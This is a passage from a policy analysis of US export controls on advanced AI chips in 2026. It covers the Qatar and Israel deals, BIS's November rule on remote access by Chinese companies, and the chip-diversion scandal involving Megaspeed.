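Commerce can still ask for investment later. It has agreed to authorize the exports, which suggests companies will need individual licences as they order the chips. Officials could slow those licences if promised Qatari projects did not go ahead. They gave up that option for the main Emirati buyers when BIS loosened the controls on the UAE in July 2026, as Freifeld reported.

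### Nvidia's plans in Israel

A week after the Qatar announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said that four partners would install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel in phases through 2030. The work had already begun. The partners, Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, all build or run data centers.

Nvidia's announcement covers a supplier's planned sales, whereas the Qatar deal is an agreement between governments. The announcement describes benefits for Israeli startups, researchers and companies but mentions no Israeli investment in the United States or assurance from the Israeli government. ABC News' *Nvidia and others unveil plans for AI factory build-out in Israel* (2026), an Associated Press report, also mentions neither. The new investment it describes is from the United States into Israel, where Nvidia has chosen the town of Kiryat Tivon for a research campus with room for 10,000 workers.

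Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) gives more detail on the buyers:

- SDS, an Israeli company, is expected to receive about 100,000 chips by 2029.
- Nebius, a Dutch company, has committed to tens of thousands and rents space from an Israeli data center owner.
- Crusoe is American and Highrise AI is Canadian, and both also rely on local property developers.

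Globes puts the deals at 450 to 500 megawatts and $25 billion to $30 billion. The power is close to the 506 megawatts calculated earlier for a site with 200,000 GB300s. The cost is higher than the $21 billion calculated for that site, perhaps because the Israeli plans include Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

If BIS had counted chips by company, it is not clear that any of the four would have had to invest. SDS would have reached the threshold only if its 100,000 chips were on average twice as fast as GB300s. If BIS had counted by country, Israel would have crossed the threshold, and matching the whole project one-to-one would have meant investing $25 billion to $30 billion in the United States. The four companies come from four countries, so officials would also have had to decide whose money counted. It would be odd to ask the Israeli government to match a data center whose American owner rents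 its computing power to Microsoft or Google.

Commerce may have had no opportunity to set terms for Israeli buyers. Israel is not among the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirements in November. If Israeli buyers need no licence under the older country rules either, officials have no approval to make conditional on investment or security promises. Electricity may be the greater obstacle. Israel's electricity regulator stopped issuing licences to data center developers in July 2026 and had not resumed by the end of November, according to Globes.

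### Licences for computing power rented to Chinese companies

BIS's November 2026 rule closes much of a gap that had let Chinese companies use American chips without importing them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet did not count as an export. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

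Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

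"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of computing power used in Biden's rule. That is about 760 H100s, or at most a few hundred GB300s. BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share work over a network, so a Chinese company could not avoid the limit by renting 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might treat them as one and whether to keep such customers' computing separate.

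A data center operator may also need a licence for chips it already has. If it bought them to serve Brazilian banks and later rents a large share to a Chinese AI developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transaction. This applies even if the owner was not involved in the original export. Without this provision, an operator could import chips for an approved customer and replace that customer a month later.

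BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it reasons that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter for the data center that Nscale is building in Norway for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If ByteDance used the site only to recommend videos, Nscale might not need a licence. If ByteDance used enough of the chips to train general AI models, the rule would apply even though Norway is a close American ally. The same chips can do both jobs, so Nscale would need to know what ByteDance was running on them.

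Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Data center companies could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed contracts with Chinese customers. They could reasonably object if BIS now treated those contracts as suspect from the start.

### Five more countries and an exclusion for American companies

BIS also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

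This power lets officials respond if smuggling moves again, but smugglers could still use an unlisted country until officials notice. Governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

The licence requirement for the five countries does not cover chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The exclusion requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So Microsoft could receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

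The exclusion depends on a company's nationality, not on how much it invests. A Malaysian company that spent $10 billion on a data center in Texas would still need a license for chips at home. It could avoid the requirement by moving its headquarters to the United States or selling itself to an American parent. The UAE's G42 is considering a similar step to keep its access. The Malaysian company could also rent computing power from an American company in Malaysia. Either choice helps American companies, but neither necessarily leads to a new American data center.

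As in the Gulf, American ownership does not by itself prevent diversion through rented computing power. A separate BIS requirement for data centers serving Chinese companies covers that risk in every country.

### Effective dates and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. The main dates are:

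| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS released the text |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centers already serving the restricted companies to get a licence |

Data centers that continue such services without a licence more than 90 days after the rule took effect may face export restrictions. BIS also allowed 30 days for certain shipments already on their way.

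BIS replaced the unenforced worldwide licence requirement in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule with its older country-based requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, it also removed several licence exceptions and the classification it had used to control the weights of advanced models. BIS kept the rule's licence exception for companies involved in manufacturing advanced computing products, and the provision that applies US controls to advanced computing items made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination.

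Ending the worldwide requirement limits the investment condition, because officials can attach a condition to a licence only if the buyer needs a licence. To demand investment from a German or Norwegian company buying chips for ordinary customers, Commerce would first have to write a new rule. It could more easily demand investment from buyers in countries where licences are still required, including Qatar, Saudi Arabia and now Malaysia.

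BIS's summary of the rule contains no investment test, and neither Morrison Foerster nor Wiley describes one. Case-by-case review leaves officials some discretion, so they could still raise investment in private talks with an applicant or its government. The applicant could respond that BIS justified the rule entirely on security grounds.

### Diversion and the aims of the March draft

The November rule followed a scandal over chip diversion. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Nvidia reinstated him later in the month.

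Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce and the Justice Department responded that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

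This dispute may explain the unusual way the administration produced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A rule written outside Commerce was less likely to include Lutnick's approach of pressing buyers for investment. But Commerce announced the Qatar deal four days after the rule took effect, and it did not publish a ratio for that deal either. The rule's authorship can therefore be only part of the reason that investment disappeared from view.

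The March draft's checks against diversion depended mainly on the number of chips, whereas the November rule is based on where the chips go and who uses them. The table applies both to some simplified examples.

| Example | March 2026 draft, as reported | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A German company buys 5,000 GB300s for its own use | Government assurances or clearance from Commerce | No new licence requirement |
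| A Malaysian company buys 500 GB300s | Faster approval or an exemption | Licence |
| A Norwegian data center buys 5,000 GB300s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Government assurances or clearance from Commerce | Licence |
| An Indian company buys 500,000 GB300s for Indian customers | Investment, security guarantees or both | No new licence requirement |

The November rule is better aimed at smuggling and remote access than the March draft was. A small order in Malaysia may deserve more attention than a large one in Germany, and BIS can check it without reviewing every commercial data center in Europe. The rule also puts much less strain on BIS's small staff than a worldwide licence system would have. But BIS will still have to identify hidden Chinese customers around the world, which is harder than counting chips in a building.

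The rule does less about the security of very large sites, which Saif Khan had thought the draft could improve. The Indian company in the table could build a cluster big enough to train a leading model without giving the US government new assurances about theft or sabotage, provided it served no restricted customers. BIS also removed the separate export controls on the model weights that such a site might hold. When Commerce dropped the draft's highest tier, it removed a safeguard for people who worried about the concentration of computing power abroad, and not only about China.

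Bills in Congress also concentrate on China and on American supply. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China and requiring Commerce to track exported chips. According to Fudan University, the GAIN AI Act would stop chipmakers from exporting their more powerful chips until they had met demand in the United States. Like the investment condition, the act is based on the scarcity of chips, but it would direct chips to American buyers instead of bringing in foreign capital.
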